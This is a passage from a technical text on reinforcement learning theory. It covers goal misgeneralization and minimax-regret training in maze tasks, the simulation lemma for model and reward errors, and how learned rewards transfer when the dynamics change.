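The transfer bound fails if the dynamics change, because the gaps change too. Suppose we add a state C to the A/B example, with a true reward of 1 per step, and at first no action leads there. Then $\pi_A$ is optimal and its regret is zero. Now suppose the dynamics change so that action $b$ leads to C. The policy $\pi_A$ still chooses $a$ and visits the same states for the same shares of time, so every ratio is 1 and the bound would put its regret at zero. But the best achievable return is now 99, so the gap in the start state and the regret of $\pi_A$ have both risen from 0 to 49.5. A change in the true reward could also raise the gaps without changing the visits. Training a new policy on the old reward under the new dynamics is a separate problem.

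The bound still covers some changes in the environment. Suppose the layout of a building stays fixed during each run and the policy can observe it. We can then treat the layout as part of the state, so a new mix of layouts is a new distribution of starting states. Since a run never leaves its layout, and the policy behaves the same way in it as before, the ratio of visits within a layout depends on how common the layout and its starting positions are in deployment and in training. The ratio is infinite for a layout that never appeared in training.

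### Goal misgeneralization

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies policies that face such changes. In goal misgeneralization, a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may instead learn to go to that corner, and run straight there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

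The reward is correct throughout training, so the reward error is zero. The proxy is a goal the policy behaves as if it had learned, and the designer never trains on it. Training is never perfect, and such a policy loses so little return on the training distribution that an optimizer may stop before correcting it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each configuration of the environment a level. A level distinguishes the proxy from the true goal by more than $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. It doesn't distinguish them if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

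Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return. With returns between 0 and 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return there. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. In our example, after dividing returns by 100, an optimizer that stops within 0.0001 of the best training return could produce a policy that loses half the true return in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen when training is near-optimal, and whether it does depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

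### Training on the worst case

Their remedy is to minimize the regret in the worst level rather than the average regret. For the policy in our example that follows the proxy everywhere, the two measures behave very differently as conflicts become rarer in training:

| Share of conflicts in training | Average training regret | Worst-case regret | Deployment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
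| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Average regret weights each level by its frequency, so a severe but rare failure adds little to the average. The transfer bound undoes this weighting by dividing by the frequency, which produces the factor of 5,000. Worst-case regret does not depend on the frequencies. If regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, it is at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any distribution of levels, so no ratio is needed.

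Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this in their second theorem to prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible has a deployment regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof also uses the fact that the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy observes the level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. Conversely, a policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels has a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

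If the policy can't observe the level, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two unmarked doors and the policy gets one try. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5. Once a policy reaches 0.5 there, lowering its regret below 0.5 in other levels doesn't improve the objective, even where zero is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this to their bound and suggest a refined objective that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

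Using regret rather than return as the objective also matters. Maximizing worst-case return fails if some levels are impossible. Every policy scores zero in a maze with the cheese walled off, so a policy that ignores the cheese everywhere has the same worst-case return as any other. Regret in an impossible level is zero, so these levels don't affect the worst-case regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on low-return levels instead of high-regret ones in the cheese-in-the-corner task, impossible mazes filled about 80% of the training pool in most runs. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

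### Experiments in three mazes

The theorem assumes that some procedure can find the worst levels. To test how well current methods find them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze tasks, varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the resulting policies on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behavior.

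| Task | Most training levels | Test levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third task only chests give reward, but keys are so scarce in training that a policy may learn to collect them for their own sake. Ordinary training is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. At shares below those in the table, policies trained this way were still competent. In the two cheese tasks they did well in ordinary mazes, and in the test mazes they reliably reached the empty corner or the dish.

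The regret-based methods use an adversary, a second program that selects levels where the current policy seems to have high regret. One method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a pool of high-regret levels and trains on those. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels in its pool, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

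When 1% of new levels in the cheese-in-the-corner task separated the two goals, every regret-based method produced the intended behavior, but domain randomization did not. The best combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of each level's best return, produced it in all three tasks at every positive share tested. At the lowest of these shares, the published settings imply that ACCEL drew about 1.6 million new levels in a cheese run, of which only about 16 separated the two goals. The adversary selected these levels for their high regret and filled its pool with variations on them.

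Longer training with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish task, domain randomization gradually recovered at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training reduces $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps didn't bring it to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million. A run of 200 million steps took about twice as long with regret-based methods as with domain randomization on the same hardware.

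The thresholds in the table are specific to these tasks. In the dish task, the policy's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust. The adversary picked out distinguishing levels about equally well in both cases, so the repetition seems to affect what the policy learns from a level rather than which levels the adversary finds.

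### Remaining failures

Each practical method still failed below some share of distinguishing levels, although the theorem has no such threshold. At a share of zero, the regret-based methods misgeneralized unless their edits could create distinguishing levels, because the adversary can't select a level that never enters the pool. With unrestricted edits, ACCEL worked even at zero. The guarantee for worst-case training therefore doesn't depend on how rare the distinguishing situations are, but training still needs a way to find them. Even policies with good average results missed the cheese at particular positions in the maze.

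Regret is also hard to estimate. Outside small mazes, nobody knows the best achievable return in a level, so the practical estimate is the highest return that any training run has achieved there minus the policy's current average. In the keys-and-chests task, the distinguishing levels have few chests, and a policy that wastes time on keys rarely gets a high return by luck. Its best past run therefore scores about the same as its average run, and the estimated regret is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Computing the exact regret required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level, which isn't practical for larger tasks.

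The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly such cases. The adversary can measure regret only under the reward it is given. If the designer trains on the faulty proxy in the A/B example, $\pi_B$ has zero regret under that proxy, so the adversary cannot detect the error. Lowering worst-case regret would then only make the policy choose B more reliably.

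## The simulation lemma: reward error and dynamics error together

The bounds on reward error so far assumed that the policy trains in the environment where it will later run. Many policies instead train in a model of that environment, because real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies methods such as Dreamer, which learn to predict both the next state and the reward and then train a policy entirely on simulated runs. Either prediction can be wrong, and the simulation lemma bounds the resulting gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality.

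Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original simulation lemma for an exploration algorithm. The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities in states it has visited often, then plans with the estimates. The lemma guarantees that if the estimates are accurate enough, every policy's return under them is close to its real return. Later work turned this guarantee into an exact identity.

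### The identity

Let $\hat P$ be the model's dynamics and $\hat R$ its reward. Write $\hat V^\pi$ for the values of policy $\pi$ in the model and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its return there. The starting distribution and the discount factor are the same as in reality. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[e(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

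$d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the real environment. The bracket is the model's one-step error, which consists of the reward error and the error in the expected value of the next state. The expectations under the real dynamics and the model's dynamics both use the model's value function.

To prove the identity, write the Bellman equation for each process, subtract, and add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V^\pi(s')$:

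$$\hat V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[e+\gamma\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)\hat V^\pi(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P\,\big(\hat V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the difference we started with, one real step later and discounted by $\gamma$. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives the discounted sum of one-step errors along a real run, plus a remainder that shrinks to zero. Averaging over starting states and grouping the terms by state-action pair gives the identity. If $\hat P=P$, the identity reduces to the earlier formula for reward error alone.

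*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) proves the dynamics part differently. It uses runs that follow the real dynamics for $j$ steps and the model afterwards. Raising $j$ by one switches a single step from the model to the real dynamics, and these changes add up to the full difference between a model run and a real one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove the identity with both errors for runs of fixed length. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use the whole history of a run.

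The two errors can interact. A reward error in a state that the policy never visits has no effect on its predicted return if the dynamics are correct, but it can have one if they are wrong. In the A/B example, suppose the model moves from A to B with probability 0.01 per step, although in reality A is absorbing. The true return of $\pi_A$ is 49.5. The model predicts a return of 24.9 if it has the correct reward of 0 in B, and 74.1 if it has the proxy reward of 1 there. The reward error in B changes the prediction by about 49, even though $\pi_A$ never reaches B, because the model predicts visits to B from A.

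### What each error costs

Let all rewards, real and modeled, lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reward error. Let $\delta$ be the largest dynamics error over state-action pairs, measured by the total variation distance between the real and modeled next-state distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other.

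The reward part of the identity is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For the dynamics part, the worst case moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from the state with the lowest value to the state with the highest. Values in the model range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this changes the expected next value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

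The dynamics term has an extra horizon factor because a wrong transition can change every later reward, whereas a reward error changes only the reward at that step. A wrong transition can happen at any step, and each one can lower the return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the reward term is 1 and the dynamics term is 99, while the highest possible return is 100.

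This is far less demanding than the original condition, which limited the error in each transition probability. To guarantee returns within 1 in a process with 1,000 states and $\gamma=0.99$, Kearns and Singh's condition requires an accuracy of about $5\times10^{-16}$, up to a constant factor, while the bound above requires only about $2\times10^{-7}$. Kearns and Singh wanted to show that the number of trials grows at most polynomially, and their condition was enough for that.

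Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from the lemma that reward error is less severe than error in the dynamics model. This holds in the worst case when the two errors are numerically equal. But every real step gives the designer a correct sample of the dynamics, while a sample of the true reward may need a person's judgment. Timor and colleagues note that reward samples are typically harder to obtain. A learned reward may therefore have much larger errors than the learned dynamics.

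Total variation distance can also exaggerate the harm, because it doesn't depend on how much the confused states differ in value. Zhu and colleagues show that the distance can be 1, its maximum, while the model still gives every policy exactly the right value. This happens, for example, if there are two identical rooms and the model always predicts the wrong one. They also show that an arbitrarily small dynamics error can reverse the ranking of two actions. If one action reaches a goal with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, errors of 0.001 are enough, although choosing the worse action lowers the chance of reaching the goal by only 0.001.

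### Coupling the two processes

The dynamics term of 99 is about twice as large as it needs to be. We can tighten it by running the real process and the model side by side from the same starting state with the same policy. Two distributions at total variation distance $\delta$ share $1-\delta$ of their probability. So whenever the two runs are in the same state, we can draw their actions and next states jointly (a coupling) so that they reach the same next state with probability at least $1-\delta$.

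After $t$ steps, the runs are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Until they separate, their rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and afterwards by at most 1. Summing over time gives

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))}.$$

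Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap at each step. With the same numbers as before, the dynamics term falls from 99 to about 49.7. The reward term falls from 1 to about 0.5, because a reward error adds nothing to the bound once the runs have separated.

The linear bound in effect counts repeated separations of the same runs. After 200 steps with $\delta=0.01$, it counts $200\times0.01=2$ separations per run, but the probability that the runs have separated is at most 0.87.

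| Dynamics error $\delta$ | Linear term | Coupled term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors the two terms are nearly equal, and Lobel and Parr show that the older bound is the best possible linear approximation near zero error. The older bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, because no two returns can differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. This threshold is about 0.0101 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 0.001 at $\gamma=0.999$. The coupled bound never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$.

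This bound also can't be improved without further assumptions. In Lobel and Parr's example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever in the true environment. In the model, it gives $1-\varepsilon$ and leads with probability $\delta$ per step to a state that gives no reward. When both errors are 1%, the true return is 100 and the model predicts 49.75, a gap exactly equal to the bound. The linear bound is looser because it assumes that the model's values span the full range from 0 to 100 even when its transitions are wrong at every step. Here, even with correct rewards, the transition error lowers the model's highest value to about 50.

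### Why regret doubles both terms

Regret compares the values of two policies in the real process, so bounding it requires applying the lemma to each policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy planned in the model. As with reward error alone, its regret is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ plus the amounts by which the model underestimates the value of $\pi^*$ and overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. Each of these amounts can be as large as the lemma allows, so the regret bound contains the reward and dynamics terms twice each.

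With 1% error in both reward and dynamics, doubling the coupled bound gives 100.5, which is more than any policy can lose. Total failure is possible at these error levels. Suppose the first action leads either to state X, which gives reward 1 per step forever, or to state Y, which gives 0 forever. In the model, the reward is $\varepsilon$ too low in X and $\varepsilon$ too high in Y. The model also has a probability $\delta$ per step of moving from X to a state that gives 0 forever, and the same probability of moving from Y to a state that gives 1 forever. The planner picks whichever of X and Y has the higher value in the model.

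| Reward error $\varepsilon$ | Dynamics error $\delta$ | Model's value of X | Model's value of Y | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 49 | 51 | 99 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 47.9 | 52.1 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 49.75 | 50.25 | 99 |

Reward error alone must exceed 0.5 for the planner to choose Y, while dynamics error alone must exceed only about 0.0101. In the last row, each error is harmless alone, but together they cause the planner to lose all the available reward.

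Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a planner's tendency to exploit errors in its model "planner overfitting" and limit it by restricting the policies the planner can choose. The regret is then at most the loss from the restriction plus twice the largest evaluation error within the restricted set. One such restriction makes every policy take a random action with some probability $\eta$. The loss from this restriction is at most $\eta/[(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\eta))]$, which is nearly the coupled dynamics term with $\eta$ in place of $\delta$, since a random action can also permanently separate a run from the optimal one. In small random decision processes, planning with a moderate amount of randomness gave the best real returns, and the best amount fell as the model's data increased. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade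 and colleagues, 2022) discusses another such restriction, planning with a shorter horizon.

### Deciding when to trust the model

The lemma also implies that if a new policy beats a reference policy in the model by more than the sum of their largest possible evaluation errors, it also beats the reference policy in reality. Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to each decision. Their planner departs from the reference policy only where the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model's error, and the performance difference lemma then guarantees that the real return doesn't fall.

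With worst-case errors, such a rule would reject almost everything early in a long task. For an undiscounted 100-step run with errors of 0.01 in both rewards and dynamics, their bound on the error in one action's value is 50.5 at the first step. Comparing two actions doubles this to 101, which exceeds the maximum return of 100. With ten steps left, the doubled bound is only 1.1 out of a possible 10. They therefore also calibrate the bound on past comparisons with known outcomes.

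On three tool-use benchmarks, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B completed 63.5% of the tasks on its own, 50.8% when it always followed its world model, and 91.6% with the rule. The pattern was the same for an agent built on Qwen3-8B.

When a planned policy fails, it may be impossible to tell from its runs whether the model or the planner caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues define the model's share of the regret as the extra return that the same planner would have earned with a perfect model. They prove that running the deployed policy, however many times, is not enough in general to determine this share, because it may depend on actions that the policy never takes and that someone would have to try.

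### When nearly right is good enough

Total variation distance gives no credit for a near miss. If a deterministic model puts a robot arm one millimeter from its true position, the distance is 1, as if the model had put it in another room. Timor and colleagues instead measure the distance between the predicted state and the real one. They assume that the dynamics, the reward and the policy are all Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a constant factor. With constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$, deterministic dynamics, and largest errors $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}}$,

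$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}},$$

provided that $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. The product $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ limits how much a small difference in position can grow in one step. Take $\gamma=0.99$, $L_r=1$ and a policy that always chooses the same action, so that $L_\pi=0$. If differences neither grow nor shrink ($L_f=1$), the coefficient of the dynamics error is 9,900, the same as in the linear bound. If they shrink by a tenth per step, it is about 908. The environment then corrects most of the drift by itself, and the extra factor no longer grows with the horizon.

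Timor and colleagues tested the bound in 525 simulated configurations. It held in all of them and was almost exact in a few, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap.

They also use the bound to divide a budget between transition samples and reward labels, assuming that both errors fall as powers of the sample size. If the two powers are equal, the bound is smallest when spending on each kind of data is proportional to the error term left after that spending. Suppose both errors fall as one over the square root of the sample size with the same constant, and the dynamics coefficient is 99 times the reward coefficient. Even if a reward label costs 100 times as much as a transition, minimizing the bound means spending about 4.6 times as much on transitions as on labels. If the actual effect of dynamics error is much smaller than its coefficient implies, this split would spend too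 much on transitions.

### Average model error

Designers can't check the worst-case error of a learned model any more than that of a learned reward. But the identity averages both errors over $d^\pi$, so the earlier change of distribution still works. If $\delta(s,a)$ is the total variation error at one pair,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ C(\pi)\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu|e|}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta(s,a)]}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right].$$

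A regret bound needs this for both $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so the data must cover both policies in the real environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the identity, for dynamics error alone, that uses the model's occupancies and the real environment's values. A designer can compute those occupancies without running the policy in the real environment, but the data must then cover everywhere the policy goes in the model, including states it could never reach in reality.

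The improvement from coupling also disappears, because an error with a small average can still be concentrated where it changes the return most. Suppose the first step of a run really leads to a state that gives reward 1 forever, but the model predicts a state that gives no reward. The model is correct everywhere else. The policy spends 0.01 of its discounted time at the first step, so the average error under its own occupancy is only 0.01. Yet the predicted return is wrong by 99, which is exactly the linear bound.

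Luo and colleagues present another version, which replaces the coverage ratio with a limit, in every state, on the KL divergence between the policy's action distribution and that of the data-collecting policy. The term for this divergence in the bound also grows with the square of the horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of $1.25\times10^{-5}$ nats brings the term to 100, so the bound is informative only for policies that behave almost exactly like the one that collected the data.

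One way to avoid the squared horizon is to train the model on a different objective. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare models trained to predict single steps with models trained adversarially, where a second network learns to distinguish the model's transitions from real ones. Their bound for adversarial training grows only linearly with the horizon, because matching the distribution of visited states and actions directly controls the return. But a distribution over whole runs is harder to match than single steps. A one-step error of 0.01 can lead to a total variation distance of almost 0.5 between the occupancy measures, so two models with the same error figure under the two methods aren't necessarily equally good.

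A model can also support good decisions when some of its probabilities are inaccurate. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, estimating all the transition probabilities well enough to evaluate every policy takes a number of samples proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Finding a near-optimal policy can take far fewer, because planning mainly requires the average of the optimal value function over next states, and a sample average of one fixed function becomes accurate with far fewer samples than the individual probabilities do. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, since Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, further gains must come from what the model learns to predict well.

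## Reusing a learned reward when the dynamics change

The simulation lemma covers policies trained in an inaccurate model of the environment. A policy can also fail when the model is exact, if its reward was learned in an environment with different dynamics, such as another city or a robot arm with a lighter load. The policy may be optimal for the learned reward and still lose true reward, because errors in the learned reward that were harmless under the old dynamics can matter under the new ones.

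### What shaping leaves behind

Potential shaping is harmless only under the dynamics that produced it. Let $P^0$ be the training dynamics and $P$ the new ones, and write $P\Phi$ for the average potential of the next state after each state-action pair. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term under $P^0$, so that $e=\gamma P^0\Phi-\Phi$. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P\Phi$ gives

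$$e=\big(\gamma P\Phi-\Phi\big)+\gamma\,(P^0-P)\Phi.$$

The part in brackets is shaping under $P$, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The remaining term, $\gamma(P^0-P)\Phi$, is an ordinary reward error, and it is zero wherever the dynamics stay the same.

In the A/B example, a potential of −100 in B gave a harmless error, which added a reward of 1 per step in B and a penalty of 99 for choosing $b$. Now suppose the actions swap effects, so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A. The penalty still applies to $b$ and the extra reward to B, so a policy can now collect the extra reward without incurring the penalty. The learned reward gives $a$ a return of 99 and $b$ a return of −49.5. A perfect optimizer chooses $a$ and loses the entire 49.5 of true reward. The residue is +99 for $a$ and −99 for $b$ in the start state, and zero elsewhere.

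If the old and new next-state distributions differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, the residue is at most $\gamma\delta$ times the range of $\Phi$. The worst-case bound then gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,(\max\Phi-\min\Phi)}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The dynamics term of the simulation lemma has the same form, with the model's value function in place of $\Phi$. Values cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the training environment does not limit $\Phi$. If the potential has a range of 10,000, a change of 0.001 in the dynamics can leave a residue of 9.9, about twenty times the reward per step in A.

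Although a person would be unlikely to write such a reward by hand, inverse reinforcement learning may well produce one, because rewards that differ only by shaping explain an expert's behavior equally well in a single environment.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$ to show how bad the result can be. Runs start in either state with equal probability. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The objective also includes an entropy bonus, equal to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per step when both actions are equally likely. With this bonus, the optimal policy chooses better actions more often, but not always.

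Two experts demonstrate the task in different environments. In the first, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the current state and action. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it to $0.25+\beta$ for some small $\beta$.

Suppose the learned reward is −1 per step in state 1, the exact negative of the true reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the state, so the expert acts at random to collect the entropy bonus. An expert with the reversed reward would do the same, so the reversed reward fits perfectly. It fits almost perfectly in the second environment too. With $\beta=0.01$, the expert chooses action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while the best policy for the reversed reward does so 50.2% of the time. Under the reversed reward, the expert is about 0.0001 short of optimal. Separating the two percentages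 by two standard errors would take around 50,000 observed choices in state 0.

In the new environment, state 1 is permanent. In state 0, action 0 stays and action 1 moves to state 1, so the choice of action finally matters. The best policy for the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 per step, but the policy trained on the reversed reward leaves with probability 0.04. It loses about 4.81 on the true objective. (The formula printed in the paper for the new dynamics seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a loss of about 1.14. The dynamics described here reproduce the published 4.81.)

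The failure comes from the residue that the reward error leaves under the new dynamics. The error is −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, which is exactly the shaping term for potentials of 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1 under the first expert's dynamics. Under the new dynamics, the residue is +0.45 for every action that leads to state 0 and −1.35 for every action that leads to state 1. The difference of 1.8 is twice the discounted true reward for reaching state 1 on the next step, so it reverses the preference.

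Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a common way to remove the ambiguity. It doesn't help with the first expert, because every function of the state is a shaping term when actions have no effect on the next state.

### Regret as a squared distance

The 4.81 includes the entropy bonus. Compared with the best policy for the true objective, the trained policy loses 3.02 of true reward and 1.79 of entropy. Regret as defined earlier, without the bonus, is 3.14, the difference between the best achievable true return of 9.5 and this policy's 6.36. If the entropy bonus has weight $\tau$ and there are $|A|$ actions, ordinary regret exceeds regularized regret by at most $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

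Regularization makes regret much easier to analyze. Let $h(d)$ be the negative of the average entropy bonus, so that a policy's objective per step is $\langle d,R\rangle-h(d)$. The function $h$ is convex, which means that it lies above each of its tangents. The Bregman divergence measures how far above:

$$D_h(d,d')=h(d)-h(d')-\langle\nabla h(d'),\,d-d'\rangle.$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the regularized regret of $d$ equals $D_h(d,d^*)$, where $d^*$ is the optimal occupancy measure. At the optimum, no small feasible change improves the objective, so $R$ and $\nabla h(d^*)$ can differ only by a shaping term. Replacing $R$ with $\nabla h(d^*)$ in the formula for regret therefore gives $D_h(d,d^*)$.

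With the usual Shannon entropy, the divergence is $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. In the two-state example, the policies differ only in state 0, by 1.32 nats. The trained policy spends an average of 3.64 discounted steps there, which gives $3.64\times 1.32\approx 4.81$.

Let $\|e\|_P$ be the length of the reward error after subtracting the closest shaping term under dynamics $P$. For a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, the regularized regret per step satisfies

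$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\|e\|_P^2\ \le\ \mathrm{Reg}_\tau\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|e\|_P^2.$$

The constant $\eta$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $h$, and $\sigma$ depends on the environment, the strength of regularization and the size of the rewards. The bounds are quadratic in the reward error, so halving the error divides the upper bound by four. This is because a small reward error moves the optimum by a proportional amount, and a smooth objective falls from its peak with the square of the distance.

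The lower bound makes it possible to learn about the reward from behavior, because if the expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward must be close to the true one, up to shaping under the expert's dynamics. Without regularization, this inference fails because a reward of zero everywhere makes every expert optimal. Only an upper bound remains, and it is linear in the error.

### The angle between two environments

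An expert's exact policy determines the true reward up to a shaping term, and each environment has its own space of such terms. If two environments' spaces share only the constants, which belong to every such space, the two experts' exact policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The recovered reward then transfers to any dynamics.

The two-state example meets this condition for every $\beta>0$, but the learned reward still fails. A policy can be estimated only approximately from demonstrations, so the learned reward can be slightly wrong in both environments. If the two shaping spaces are nearly parallel, an error in the reward can be close to both spaces but far from every constant function.

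Principal angles measure how nearly parallel two spaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one space and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between unit vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen in their respective spaces, and the procedure continues until the dimensions run out. For two planes that cross in a line, the first principal angle is zero because both planes contain the line, and the second is the angle at which the planes cross.

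The first principal angle between two shaping spaces is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero only if the spaces share another direction. In the example, $\theta_2$ is 0.37° when $\beta=0.01$ and 36° when $\beta=0.75$, the largest $\beta$ allowed.

A large change in the transition probabilities doesn't guarantee a large angle. With $\beta=0$, every transition probability differs by 0.5 between the two experts' environments, yet the shaping spaces are identical because actions have no effect in either environment.

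Suppose that both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the policy trained on it has a regularized regret, under any dynamics, of at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The quadratic lower bound implies that the reward error is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of each shaping space. It follows by trigonometry that the error is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ of a constant. A constant error causes no regret in any environment, so the quadratic upper bound uses this distance to bound the regret in any new environment.

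The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 98,000 at 0.37° and about 11 at 36°. With more than two experts, the theorem can be applied to the pair with the largest angle, although the bound may be loose.

### One expert and a small change

With a single expert, the reward can still transfer to similar dynamics. How well it transfers now depends on the largest principal angle, $\theta_{\max}$, between the old and new shaping spaces. Its sine is the largest fraction of an old shaping term's length that can remain after subtracting the closest new one. In the example, the angle between the first expert's environment and the new environment is 49°. The error has length 2 after subtracting the best constant, and a length of 1.51 remains under the new dynamics.

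If the expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the regularized regret per step under $P$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. The sine is at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{|S|/|A|}$ times the size of the change in the transition matrix. For nearly identical environments the second term is therefore small. More demonstrations reduce only the first term, because they reveal nothing about the shaping term in the learned reward.

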